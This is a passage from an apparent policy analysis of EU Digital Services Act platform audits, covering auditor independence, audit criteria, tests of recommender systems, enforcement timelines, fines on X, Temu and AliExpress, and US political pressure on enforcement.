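The law settles the first step. The second is plausible but hard to measure, because audit firms don't publish what they earn from each platform. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Firms of that size would survive losing one DSA contract, so they are less dependent than a small specialist would be. But the technology companies are few, and they are also potential clients for financial audits, tax advice and consulting.

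There is good evidence that auditors take their standards largely from the benchmarks that the platforms supply. Deloitte, which performs these audits, explained in its *Internet Regulation Updater* that the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. It added that management and its chosen auditor could discuss what remarks the auditor might make on the benchmarks, and when. The platform must not influence the auditor's conclusions, and such a discussion comes close to doing so.

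Auditors face some pressure to be careful. Their reports are public, the Commission can question them, and a firm may be embarrassed if it passes a platform shortly before the platform receives a large fine. But the DSA sets no fine for a careless audit, and in its report on X, BDO disclaims responsibility to anyone except X, as far as the law permits. The check on past audits also adds little if the same firm did last year's audit.

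The record only partly supports the conclusion. In the first two rounds, 35 of the 42 overall opinions or refusals were negative, which would not have happened if auditors simply sold good results. Most platforms also kept auditors that had given them negative opinions. However, those opinions mostly rested on failures that a company can correct by improving a form or sending emails faster. FTI was the only auditor to fail a platform on systemic risk in the first round, and it lost that client. One case is too few to establish a pattern, and Pornhub did not react in the same way.

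Caution could explain much of the same behaviour. An accounting firm that fears being sued will avoid novel judgments whoever pays it. All of the auditors depended on their clients for payment, yet FTI reached conclusions where EY, KPMG and BDO did not, so professional habits seem to matter as well as money. Before the first reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors could standardise the work, and that subcontracting and tight timetables could dilute ambitious methods for examining algorithms. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because changing who pays the auditors would do little to reduce their caution.

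### Rotation, appointment and pooled payment

The DSA lets a firm audit the same platform for up to ten consecutive years, which is a weak form of rotation. The first audits covered the year from August 2023, so the limit will not force any platform to change firms before 2033. A shorter limit would prevent long, comfortable relationships and bring in auditors with fresh questions. But each new firm would have to learn a complicated system, and there are few firms to choose from. A platform that moved from EY to Deloitte would get another member of the same industry group, with the same guidance on investigations.

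Rotation can even help a platform escape criticism by giving it a respectable reason to drop an awkward auditor. A fixed term of perhaps three years, during which the platform could not dismiss the firm without the regulator's consent, would have protected FTI better. It would also have forced X to face the same auditor a year after rejecting its recommendations.

Having the regulator appoint auditors would take that choice away from the audited company. Terzis and colleagues note that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition among the largest digital companies, lets the Commission appoint outside auditors for its inspections. The DSA gives it a similar power in its investigations. Extending this power to the yearly audit would make an auditor's future work depend on satisfying the Commission. The Commission could also tell the auditor in confidence what it was investigating and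 why, which would remove the reason auditors have given for withholding conclusions.

If the Commission appointed the auditors, it would have to find, instruct and check them for 28 services, when it has already struggled to fill its own posts. The audit firms might also start to tell the Commission what it wanted to hear, and a platform under investigation would argue in court that they had. The risk of such bias would be lower if a body independent of the officials who bring the cases appointed the auditors instead.

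Under pooled payment, platforms would pay into a common fund, which would pay the auditors. The supervisory fee shows that the EU can collect money this way, but also that companies will litigate over the formula. Pooling alone would change little if X could still choose BDO. If platforms no longer appointed their auditors, pooling would remove the last direct financial tie between them. The fund could also pay for second audits of randomly chosen platforms. With 28 services and three second audits a year, each auditor would know that its work had about a one-in-nine chance of being repeated by another firm.

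AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two campaigning non-profits, have suggested relying more on "adversarial" auditors, who work without a contract or the platform's agreement. They argue that such auditors run less risk of capture. Both organisations do this work and would benefit if it had a larger role. They are right about the incentives, but these auditors lack the access to internal systems that Article 37 provides, and someone has to fund them. Adversarial auditors are better suited to checking the official audits than to replacing them.

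None of these arrangements would by itself overcome an auditor's fear of contradicting the regulator. To reduce that fear, the rules could state that an open investigation is no reason to withhold a conclusion, and could protect auditors from liability if they reasoned carefully from the evidence they had. Holznagel's first recommendation is also to stop auditors from skipping duties that are under investigation. Such rules would be much easier to introduce than a new system of appointment, and a group of states that wanted private audits of AI developers could include them in the law from the start.

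The Commission has addressed parts of the problem. Its delegated regulation requires auditors to publish their contracts with the platforms and explain any gap in their conclusions. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on the protection of minors. Most platforms now use these as a benchmark, and they give auditors a firmer basis for disagreeing with a client. The Commission's decision on X showed that it would not defer to a favourable audit. It had not formally addressed the disclaimers by December 2025, according to Albert, and KPMG and Deloitte were still issuing them a year later. Article 37 lets the Commission set the rules for these audits, so it could propose banning the disclaimers by amending its own regulation, without a new law.

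## What auditors measured: audit criteria and the testing of algorithms

Even an independent auditor has to decide what counts as compliance and how to check it. The DSA often leaves both open. It requires platforms to act "without undue delay" and to describe their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language", but it sets no time limit in hours and no readability test. In the first round of audits, the platforms supplied many of the missing definitions. Judging by the published reports, the auditors looked mainly at documents, settings and records, and much less at how recommender systems work in practice for users.

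### The law and the company's reading of it

Audit criteria are the standards an auditor uses to judge whether a platform has met a duty. The European Commission's delegated regulation requires the auditor to describe these criteria in its report and base them on information from the platform, including its benchmarks.

Holznagel found that, in its audit of Facebook, EY usually copied the wording of each duty into the report as the criterion and added Meta's definition of any vague terms, if Meta had one. For the duty to handle users' complaints about moderation decisions, Meta defines "timely" and "without undue delay" as 72 hours. An audit against that definition checks whether Meta kept to 72 hours, but not whether 72 hours is fast enough to meet the legal duty. Meta could therefore pass every year while breaking the law, since 72 hours might be too slow for, say, a politician whose account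 Facebook wrongly blocks two days before an election.

A definition can also determine whom a duty protects. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data, when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that the audit of Facebook equated reasonable certainty with the user's stated age. Under that definition, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult, even if Meta's other data strongly suggest otherwise. Meta's definition has some basis in the law, because Article 28 does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor, but that hardly entitles a platform to ignore data it already has. The Commission has since issued preliminary findings against Meta over minors' access to its services, according to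 The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*.

Platforms also have a reason to set themselves easy targets. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of all 19 first-round audit reports, describes how YouTube gave itself four days to send each moderation decision to an EU database. It missed that deadline for 14% of decisions, and its auditor marked it down. With a longer deadline, YouTube might have had a clean result for the same conduct.

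EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no passage in the Facebook report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. He argues that a platform's benchmarks can supply the units of measurement but cannot determine what the law means, because Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the DSA itself. The delegated regulation is ambiguous, but it lets auditors attach critical remarks about benchmarks to a positive conclusion, which would make little sense if they had to accept every benchmark they received.

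Other auditors showed that the requirements could be interpreted. Deloitte concluded that a transmission by Zalando, an online fashion shop, was not made "without undue delay" because it came several weeks after the decision. FTI applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions and disclosed the benchmark it used.

An auditor may miss a problem if it has not first interpreted the rule. Campaign groups had complained that when users chose an unprofiled feed on Facebook or Instagram, the choice did not last. EY raised no objection, and Holznagel suspects this was because the firm had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

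### A standard made for other kinds of audit

Most first-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on matters other than historical financial information. Its techniques come from financial auditing, and Solarova and colleagues list five:

- **Inspection:** examining records, policies, settings or samples of code, such as the document that lists a recommender system's main inputs.
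- **Observation:** watching someone carry out a procedure, for instance a moderator handling a complaint.
- **Inquiry:** asking people who know, typically managers.
- **Confirmation:** getting evidence directly from a third party, such as a contractor.
- **Re-performance:** carrying out a procedure again independently, for example recalculating a published figure.

These techniques suit bookkeeping. If a rule that two managers must approve every payment works in March, it will normally work in April unless someone changes it. But a recommender system learns from new data, and its owner constantly tries out new versions, so an auditor who inspects it in March may learn little about how it will behave in April.

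*From Ambiguity to Accountability*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's analysis of first-round audits of recommender systems, reports that KPMG found the options TikTok offers its users did alter the recommendations. But KPMG wrote that it could not establish this for the entire audit period, because it did not have evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its systems.

Inquiry is also weak because the company's account of its own system may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. The study found that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would test the system against a false description of it.

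Zornetta found that the auditors relied more on "substantive testing", which examines samples and outcomes directly, than on checks of internal controls. But many of these tests were limited. EY, for example, inspected one report of illegal content on Facebook and confirmed that the sender got a receipt, which provides no evidence about how Facebook ranks posts.

Auditors could have done more within the rules, so ISAE 3000 is only partly to blame. The delegated regulation defines tests to include measurements and experiments on algorithms, but requires them only where the auditor has reasonable doubts about the information or considers tests necessary. Holznagel argues that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given auditors ample reason to doubt whether platforms had properly assessed the risks of their recommender systems.

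The standard of proof may have made auditors cautious. The regulation requires "reasonable assurance", so the auditor has to state positively that the platform complied. Under the weaker standard of "limited assurance", the auditor would state only that it had found no sign of a material error. Zornetta notes that the stronger standard has rarely been applied to corporate systems that are hard to quantify, even in environmental and social reporting.

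EY, KPMG and Deloitte all protected themselves with similar disclaimers. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls the disclaimer a white flag, arguing that these risks are reasons to examine an algorithm more closely.

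A more charitable reading is that EY wanted to keep readers from mistaking a report on legal duties for a certificate that the whole algorithm works well. EY did examine some code and documentation where a duty required it. This reading is reasonable for a narrow duty, such as describing a recommender system's main inputs, but unconvincing for systemic risk, because an auditor can hardly judge a platform's assessment of its recommender system without forming a view of the system's design.

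### Twelve comparisons across four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared EY's first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's report on TikTok. They chose three provisions that call for technical checks: users' control over recommendations, the ban on profiling minors for advertising, and the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data such as health or political opinions. Two of the researchers read each report in full. For each of the twelve combinations of platform and provision, the team recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, admitted limits and conclusion.

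| Platform | Control over recommendations | Profiling of minors | Sensitive data in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | EY said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | EY noted that advertisers can choose only from a list without sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | EY accepted the stated age; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | EY noted that contracts made the data controller responsible for the data used in a campaign |
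| TikTok | KPMG could not confirm that the options worked throughout the period | KPMG reached no conclusion on the general duty to protect minors, because of the Commission's investigation | KPMG tested whether TikTok blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

The auditors tested different things under the same duties. A button can be easy to find and still do nothing, and only the check on YouTube tested for that directly. Even when a list contains no sensitive categories, advertisers can reach much the same people through permitted ones. They can also get around a keyword filter by targeting people's behaviour without using a forbidden word.

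The paper also reports that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not check something. The other platforms passed despite similar difficulties, even where EY gave no figures to support its claims. If this pattern is general, it gives auditors an incentive to test less, because they will then find fewer limits to admit.

However, the evidence for a general pattern is limited. The admissions came from one auditor about one platform, so KPMG's habits or TikTok's conduct could explain them. The reports on Facebook and Instagram are nearly identical, and one of TikTok's three entries concerns a related duty. The twelve comparisons therefore provide much less independent evidence than twelve separate cases would.

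KPMG's negative conclusions are also hard to reconcile with the delegated regulation, under which an auditor that merely lacks evidence should explain why it cannot reach a conclusion. A negative conclusion might still be right if TikTok had a duty to keep the missing evidence.

Auditors also tested other provisions inconsistently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the audits of eight platforms on the duty to let influencers declare that a post is commercial. All eight passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with unequal rigour. In its audit of X, FTI had a right of access but cut back its planned tests of recommender systems because the experts needed to explain them were unavailable.

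### Samples and reported figures

A large platform makes too many decisions for an auditor to check them all. The delegated regulation requires auditors to choose a representative sample without interference from the platform, and to explain its size and how they selected it. Where relevant, they must also take account of personalisation and of groups such as minors.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains why the right sample depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Posts sampled before moderation show what people upload, including what the platform later removes, while posts sampled after moderation show what users still see. An auditor with only the second sample can find illegal posts that the platform missed, but cannot tell what share of all illegal posts the platform caught.

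Simple random samples also work badly for rare harms. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 1,000 posts will contain no illegal posts about 37% of the time. Sekwenz and colleagues therefore propose samples designed for a specific risk, which reviewers then analyse post by post under the relevant law. However, reviewers can disagree about what is illegal, and a sample that deliberately concentrates on suspicious posts cannot by itself show how common they are on the platform. Solarova and colleagues, summarising earlier research on the actual audit reports, say that auditors' sampling methods varied widely and that some firms relied heavily on the platforms' self-reported data.

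Platforms must publish transparency reports with statistics on content moderation, and auditors must check them for material errors. Zornetta asked whether audits make such data more reliable. Platforms must also send their individual moderation decisions to a public EU database, which has more than nine billion entries. An auditor can therefore compare the published totals with the company's internal records and with the database.

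Deloitte applied Zalando's counting methods to the company's internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published. It also found that Booking.com had misstated the number of government orders it received about illegal or unsafe products. At LinkedIn, Deloitte could not verify the figures because the company had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced them. These checks required the companies' own records, and they add to the modest evidence that private audits can do part of a regulator's work.

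But few auditors systematically compared the transparency reports with the database, which requires no special access. X reported 19,828 automated actions against posts that broke its terms of service, but the database contained no decisions for which X had declared the use of automation. FTI nevertheless found that X had complied with the duty to submit its decisions. Differences in classification could explain some of the gap, because platforms' internal categories often do not match those of the database. But those differences would have to be very large to account for nearly 20,000 missing actions, and an auditor should at least have asked about them.

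FTI made a similar mistake about access for researchers, one of the duties over which the Commission later fined X. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that FTI judged X compliant after reviewing the company's internal processes. FTI would probably have noticed the problem if it had submitted a few test applications or interviewed rejected researchers.

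### What the published reports leave out

These studies can draw only on what auditors published. Solarova and colleagues had no access to the confidential annexes, which may contain detailed technical procedures. They also could not confirm that the auditors had run the tests described, and confidentiality agreements would probably have prevented interviews. The published descriptions may therefore understate or overstate how rigorous the tests were.

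The first audits showed some signs of serious effort. Meta (2024) says that more than 40 of its employees spent over 20,000 hours supporting those of Facebook and Instagram. The employees produced documents, answered requests for information and held meetings, which suggests that the auditors did a lot of inspection and inquiry but not necessarily much experimentation. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, quotes a Commission official who considered the first round largely a success. The Commission receives the full reports, so the official may have known of tests that outsiders could not see. But the Commission was still analysing the reports at the time, and the official was praising a system that the Commission itself had designed.

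### An audit with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding audits in which automated accounts use the live service and record how it responds. They illustrate the method with the ban on profiling minors for advertising:

1. **Create the accounts.** One group poses as users aged 14 to 17 and the other as users aged 18 to 25. Interests such as beauty, gaming and fitness are spread evenly across both groups, as are gender and location in the EU.
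2. **Give them a history.** Each account searches for and watches videos on its assigned interest.
3. **Let them use the service.** The accounts might log in every day for 20 days and interact with content for up to an hour a day.
4. **Classify the advertisements.** An advertisement counts as personalised if it relates to the account's assigned interest.
5. **Compare the groups.** If minors do not see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults, the authors conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

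This would test what the platform does over several weeks, and the same measure could be used for several platforms. But the last step should compare minors with accounts that have no history, rather than with adults. Suppose 30% of adults' advertisements match their interests, compared with 14% for minors and 8% for accounts with no history (the numbers are invented). The platform passes because minors see far fewer matching advertisements than adults. Yet they see well above the 8%, which suggests that the platform may still be profiling them for advertising, a practice the law bans outright.

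The opposite mistake is also possible, because a real difference between minors and adults may not reach statistical significance in a small test. The paper's rule would count that result as proof of profiling, so using too few accounts could lead auditors to conclude wrongly that a platform profiles minors.

A better test would compare minors with other minors. If the platform does not profile them, accounts with an interest in beauty should see beauty advertisements about as often as accounts with an interest in gaming do. Both groups should watch the same videos during the measurement, because a platform can match an advertisement to the video without using any data about the viewer.

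Even a well-designed test of this kind would not show whether Meta's definition of reasonable certainty is adequate, because test accounts with a stated age of 15 show only how the platform treats users who admit to being minors. Testers could add accounts with a stated adult age and use them as a child would, although it would be hard to decide what behaviour should make a platform reasonably certain that a user is a minor.

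Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Testers have to build separate software for each platform and adapt it to each question. The scripted accounts behave less naturally than people and cover only a small part of what users do, and earlier studies have been hard to replicate. The method also cannot assess a company's security or governance, so they recommend it as a supplement to conventional audits. They have some interest in that recommendation because they research such tests themselves. An official auditor could partly overcome these limits by using its access under Article 37 to compare the simulated accounts with records of what real minors saw.

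### Missing benchmarks and the later rounds

The auditors can reasonably reply that nobody had settled what many duties required. Albert, a critic of the audits, accepts that the systemic risk duties were new and had no established benchmarks. During the Commission's consultation, large audit firms had warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make results harder to compare and could weaken independence. They were right about comparability, although the Commission had wanted the reports to "offer a comparative basis for public scrutiny", according to a Council of the EU document.

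The lack of benchmarks probably explains some of the auditors' caution. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess a new feature's risks before launch. They did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed. To do so, they would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

The defence is much weaker where the question has a factual answer. An auditor does not need a Commission guideline to check whether a user's choice of feed lasts, whether a published total matches a public database, or whether its own validation of an age system had an error rate worth reporting. Where duties were vague, the auditor could at least have stated and explained its interpretation. Holznagel thinks some disagreement between auditors is healthy, because competing interpretations can help regulators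 and companies settle what the law means. That works only if auditors publish their reasoning, and even then a platform can choose an auditor whose interpretation it prefers.

The second round of reports, published in 2025, was more clearly presented and wider in scope. KPMG found that most auditors now included a table of results for each duty. According to Gjorgjiev and colleagues, five of the seven platforms that had signed the EU's code of conduct on hate speech included results on it. But KPMG found that many reports did not consistently explain how the auditor had tested each duty.

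Negative conclusions on the rules for recommender systems disappeared in 2025. KPMG reads this as a marked improvement, though it still found too little information on how much weight the systems give to different inputs. The platforms may have improved, or the tests may have been easier, and inconsistent descriptions of methods make it hard to tell. In its audit of Google's app store (Google, 2025), EY again left legal interpretation to management and refused to give assurance on algorithms. It added that it had not examined all of the store's algorithmic systems.

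The platforms' risk assessments also gave auditors little data on systemic risk. Liberties and EPD reviewed the second round of these assessments and found no baseline measurements and no figures on how much the platforms' systems amplified content. An auditor could have criticised those omissions or used its access to produce the figures itself.

The Commission's guidelines on minors eased the shortage of methods for one duty, but Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) still considered the assessment of risks to fundamental rights poorly specified. *Click, Branch, Audit*, their paper, presents a decision tree developed in three workshops with experts. Assessors start with one part of a platform, then identify the people it affects and how severe the harm is. The tree could make auditors' reasoning easier to compare, but it does not measure what an algorithm does.

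The 2026 audit reports are too recent for a systematic study of their methods. FTI's criticism of Pornhub and AliExpress shows that an auditor can reject its client's reasoning on the merits. It is not yet clear whether auditors also ran more demanding experiments on recommender systems.

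## Authority over firms based elsewhere: leverage, speed and political pressure

Even a well-designed test of a recommender system eventually needs something from the company, and most companies on the Commission's list are based outside the EU. The Commission cannot enter premises outside the EU, but it has still induced X, Meta and Temu to promise changes to their services. The second premise is that a regional body can compel access to systems run by firms based elsewhere. How far these promises support it depends on why the companies made them and whether another region could apply the same pressure.

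### Where the leverage comes from

The Commission's main source of leverage is the size of the EU market. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told reporters that one in five Europeans shops on AliExpress, Temu or Shein at least once a month, according to Jahangir. A company that wants to keep those customers has to deal with the Commission.

Fines make it risky to stay in the market and ignore the law. The maximum fine, 6% of worldwide turnover, would exceed €12 billion for Meta, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. In the settlement of 30 November 2026, Meta promised that users could report illegal content in two clicks instead of the usual 11 to 20, and could explain in writing why a removed post should be restored. The threat of a fine can evidently change a foreign company's product, but these changes are inexpensive,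 so they are weak evidence that Meta would hand over internal data it badly wanted to keep.

Fines so far have been well below the maximum. AliExpress was fined €550 million, less than 0.5% of the €120 billion turnover that Eunews (2026) reports for its parent, Alibaba. The maximum would have been €7.2 billion. The Commission treated the novelty of the law as a mitigating circumstance, which will be harder to justify with each case.

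The Commission also needs somebody it can hold responsible. X's main EU establishment is an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company. Under Article 13 of the DSA, a provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, whom the authorities can hold liable. But a local subsidiary or representative may have few assets and no control over the service's code.

In the X case, the Commission solved this problem with a doctrine from EU competition law, under which several companies can form a "single economic unit". If one company owns all of another, the Commission presumes that the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary unless the parent proves otherwise. According to Fabbri, X Holdings Corp. owned the Irish company, X.AI Holdings Corp. owned X Holdings, and Elon Musk was the majority shareholder of X.AI Holdings. The Commission addressed its decision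 to all four and made them jointly liable, so it can collect the whole fine from any of them.

The doctrine also affects how large a fine can be. Suppose a subsidiary has a turnover of €1 billion and belongs to a group with a turnover of €50 billion. The maximum fine is €60 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, but €3 billion if the whole group's does. Without the doctrine, a company could limit its exposure by running its European service through a small subsidiary.

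The US government objects to this approach. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission is reaching American companies that are neither present nor operating in its jurisdiction. It also argues that the decision ignores the "corporate veil", the principle that shareholders generally cannot be held responsible for what their company does. The first objection is weak for X itself, which serves millions of Europeans through an Irish company. The second is more serious. EU courts have long accepted the presumption about parent companies in competition cases, but applying it to an individual shareholder under the DSA is new. The department adds that the Commission drew in Musk's other companies that had nothing to do with X. A court could accept that complaint and still leave X's direct owners liable.

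### If a company pays, litigates, withholds a product or leaves

Paying a fine does not release a company from the duty it breached, and the Commission can add daily penalties if the breach continues. These penalties probably matter more to a rich company than the fine itself, at least if it expects the Commission to use them, because a single fine is easier to absorb. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, cite an estimate that Google earned back a €2.4 billion antitrust fine in two weeks.

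X has both appealed and complied. It could pay its fine or provide a financial guarantee until its appeals end, and the Commission declined to tell Alaphilippe which it had done. X changed the label on its blue checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", and its plan for the other breaches includes an independent audit, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*.

X and Musk asked the EU General Court on 16 February 2026 to annul the decision, according to International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*. X alleges a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors and breaches of its rights of defence, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*. The case is the first court challenge to a DSA fine. AliExpress also plans to appeal, according to DW, and Temu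 said in May that it was considering its options.

Companies have had little success in challenging their designation as very large platforms. Peers reports that Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat all lost in the General Court, and that Zalando and Amazon have appealed. Amazon won a temporary exemption from publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so litigation tends to prolong uncertainty more than it delays the duties. None of these judgments concerns an order to open a database or explain an algorithm, so the second premise has yet to be tested on such an order.

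A company can also keep a product out of the region. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States and many other countries in July 2023, but waited until December to offer it in the EU, citing uncertainty about new EU rules. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded users of its TikTok Lite app for watching videos, and promised not to bring it back to the EU. The Commission wanted that result, but it would not want companies to withhold popular products until voters blamed the regulator.

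No company has left the EU altogether over the DSA, but a smaller region could lose one more easily. If a region supplies 20% of a company's annual turnover, a maximum fine of 6% of worldwide turnover equals less than four months of regional sales. If the region supplies 2%, the same fine equals three years of regional sales, and the threat of it may drive the company out instead of making it comply. The region could seize any assets left behind, but courts elsewhere usually refuse to enforce a foreign government's fines.

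When a social network withdraws from a region, most of the harm to users there ends. Some dangerous AI models could still threaten the region after their developer withdraws, because someone elsewhere could use one to attack a hospital there. The authority would then have lost its leverage over the developer while the region still faced much of the risk. A group of states with a small market would need another source of leverage, such as control over a component the developer needs or an agreement with the developer's home government.

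The Commission cannot easily ban a company that refuses to cooperate. Peers describes the threshold for a ban as very high, since it requires a court's involvement and a platform that will not remove illegal content. A company that hides its code but removes illegal posts would mainly face fines.

### How long the cases took

The three cases that ended in fines took about two years on average from the opening of formal proceedings. *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* (The Brussels Times) gives the dates of the Temu case, and *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products* (Pala, 2026) gives those of the AliExpress case.

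| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | about 24 months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | about 19 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | about 28 months |

More than half of the time came after the preliminary findings, when the companies read the file, replied and waited for a decision. In the X case this stage lasted about 17 months, although much of the evidence was visible to anyone who used the site. Hiring more engineers would therefore only partly shorten such cases. The Commission would also need more lawyers, firmer deadlines or narrower cases, and it cannot limit a company's right to reply much without risking defeat in court.

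The average also understates how long cases take because it leaves out those still open. inSüdthüringen reports that some of these, including cases against TikTok and large pornography sites, have been running for years. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024, according to *Meta faces fines* (2026), and took 31 months to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements.

A fine also doesn't immediately fix the service. The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026, almost two years after it opened the case. Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). In November the Commission issued new preliminary findings, this time about Temu's countermeasures. One alleged fault, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily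 Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), is that Temu penalises individual stores instead of the traders behind them, so a trader who loses one store can keep selling through the others.

Delays like these would do much more damage with a system that its developer replaces every few months. If a new version appears every four months, the sixth replacement arrives as a 24-month case ends, and an order to change the original version would be almost useless.

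A slow decision can still be useful if it concerns a company's procedures. Temu has to assess its risks every year, so a ruling that its first assessment relied on the wrong kind of evidence also applies to later ones. An inspectorate for fast-changing AI systems could examine how a developer tests each version before release, and use retention orders to preserve older versions when the developer replaces them. This would help prevent future failures but would not stop a harmful version already in use.

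The DSA has two faster routes, interim measures and early settlement. Under Article 70, the Commission can order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users, based on a preliminary view that the company broke the law. A company can also settle early by making binding commitments. TikTok's commitment on its rewards scheme became binding less than four months after the Commission opened the case, because TikTok was willing to give up the scheme. A regional body cannot count on the same willingness when the disputed product is a company's main source of income.

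### Pressure from Washington

The officials who run these investigations, like ECAT's researchers, work for the European Commission, which also negotiates with the companies' home governments on trade and security. President Trump called the fine on X censorship, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described it as an attack on all American technology platforms. A few weeks after the fine, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who led early enforcement of the DSA.

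The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee has made the most detailed case against the DSA. Its *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) claims that the Commission has used more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 to press platforms to change their content rules worldwide. The committee's Democrats had already disputed an earlier report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which compares the DSA's rules on illegal content to American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright.

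The committee's concern is legitimate, because a platform that applies one set of rules everywhere may delete an American's post to satisfy Europe. But "censorship" describes the fine on X poorly, because that decision concerned a badge, an advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, and did not order X to remove anyone's posts.

In September 2026 the US government asked to join X's court case. The General Court first has to decide whether the United States has a sufficient legal interest in the result. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

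It is harder to establish whether the pressure has changed what the Commission does. *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* (Scott, 2026) argues that senior politicians can prioritise some cases over others, and that Europe's dependence on American support for Ukraine has made digital enforcement a lower priority. It also notes that the Commission had publicly rebuked more Chinese companies than American ones. The Commission denies holding back. It has fined two more Chinese companies since the article appeared, and their fines make up €750 million of the €870 million total.

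Political caution could explain this pattern, but so could the order in which cases became ready. A laboratory can test a charger quickly, while the cases against Meta involve harder questions about design and minors. The Commission has also continued to issue findings against Meta despite the threats.

The evidence of interference is stronger under other EU laws. El Periódico's *Europa tiene un problema para aplicar sus leyes digitales* (2026) reports that in 2025 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, asked for a delay to an antitrust penalty against Google for fear of upsetting a trade truce with the United States. Zenner and Koomen cite a German newspaper report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally had another fine on Google delayed in early 2026. Neither case fell under the DSA, but the same commissioners decide on DSA fines. If an inspectorate sits inside such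 an institution, its superiors can postpone the result of even excellent technical work.

### The release of the X decision

The Commission announced the fine on X in a Friday afternoon press release and did not publish the decision. Tech Policy Press reports that the House committee obtained the decision by subpoena and published all 183 pages in late January 2026. The committee called the Commission's reasoning weak and a pretext for censorship. By the end of March, Alaphilippe still could not find the decision on the Commission's website.

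The Commission may need time to remove trade secrets, but the delay was a mistake because it let the Commission's opponents introduce the decision to the public. The text helped the Commission, because readers could see how it had measured the archive's slowness and answered X's objections. A Tech Policy Press analysis used the decision's wording to rebut the committee's criticisms.

The subpoena also matters for any inspectorate that deals with foreign firms, because inspectors cannot assume that their questions and methods will stay confidential if a company's home government can force it to hand over its correspondence with them. Inspectors could keep the most sensitive material, such as the identity of test accounts, out of the documents they send to the company. But the company needs to see the evidence against it, so some exposure is unavoidable.

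### The proposed digital agency

Zenner and Koomen want to move enforcement out of the Commission in stages. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is an independent analyst. They count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them, and propose the following steps:

1. **A forum in 2027.** The existing EU bodies for data protection, platforms, AI and related fields would share evidence and methods. The Commission would chair the forum without a vote.
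2. **An agency in the EU's 2028–2034 budget period.** The EU would turn an existing body, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. It could investigate and fine both very large platforms and providers of general-purpose AI models.
3. **Full independence after a change to the EU treaties.**

The best argument for an agency is that the Commission's roles conflict. With an agency, a trade commissioner could still complain about a planned fine but would no longer sit in the body that adopts it. An agency could also use the same engineers to examine a recommender system under several laws, whereas separate authorities now have to recruit their own.

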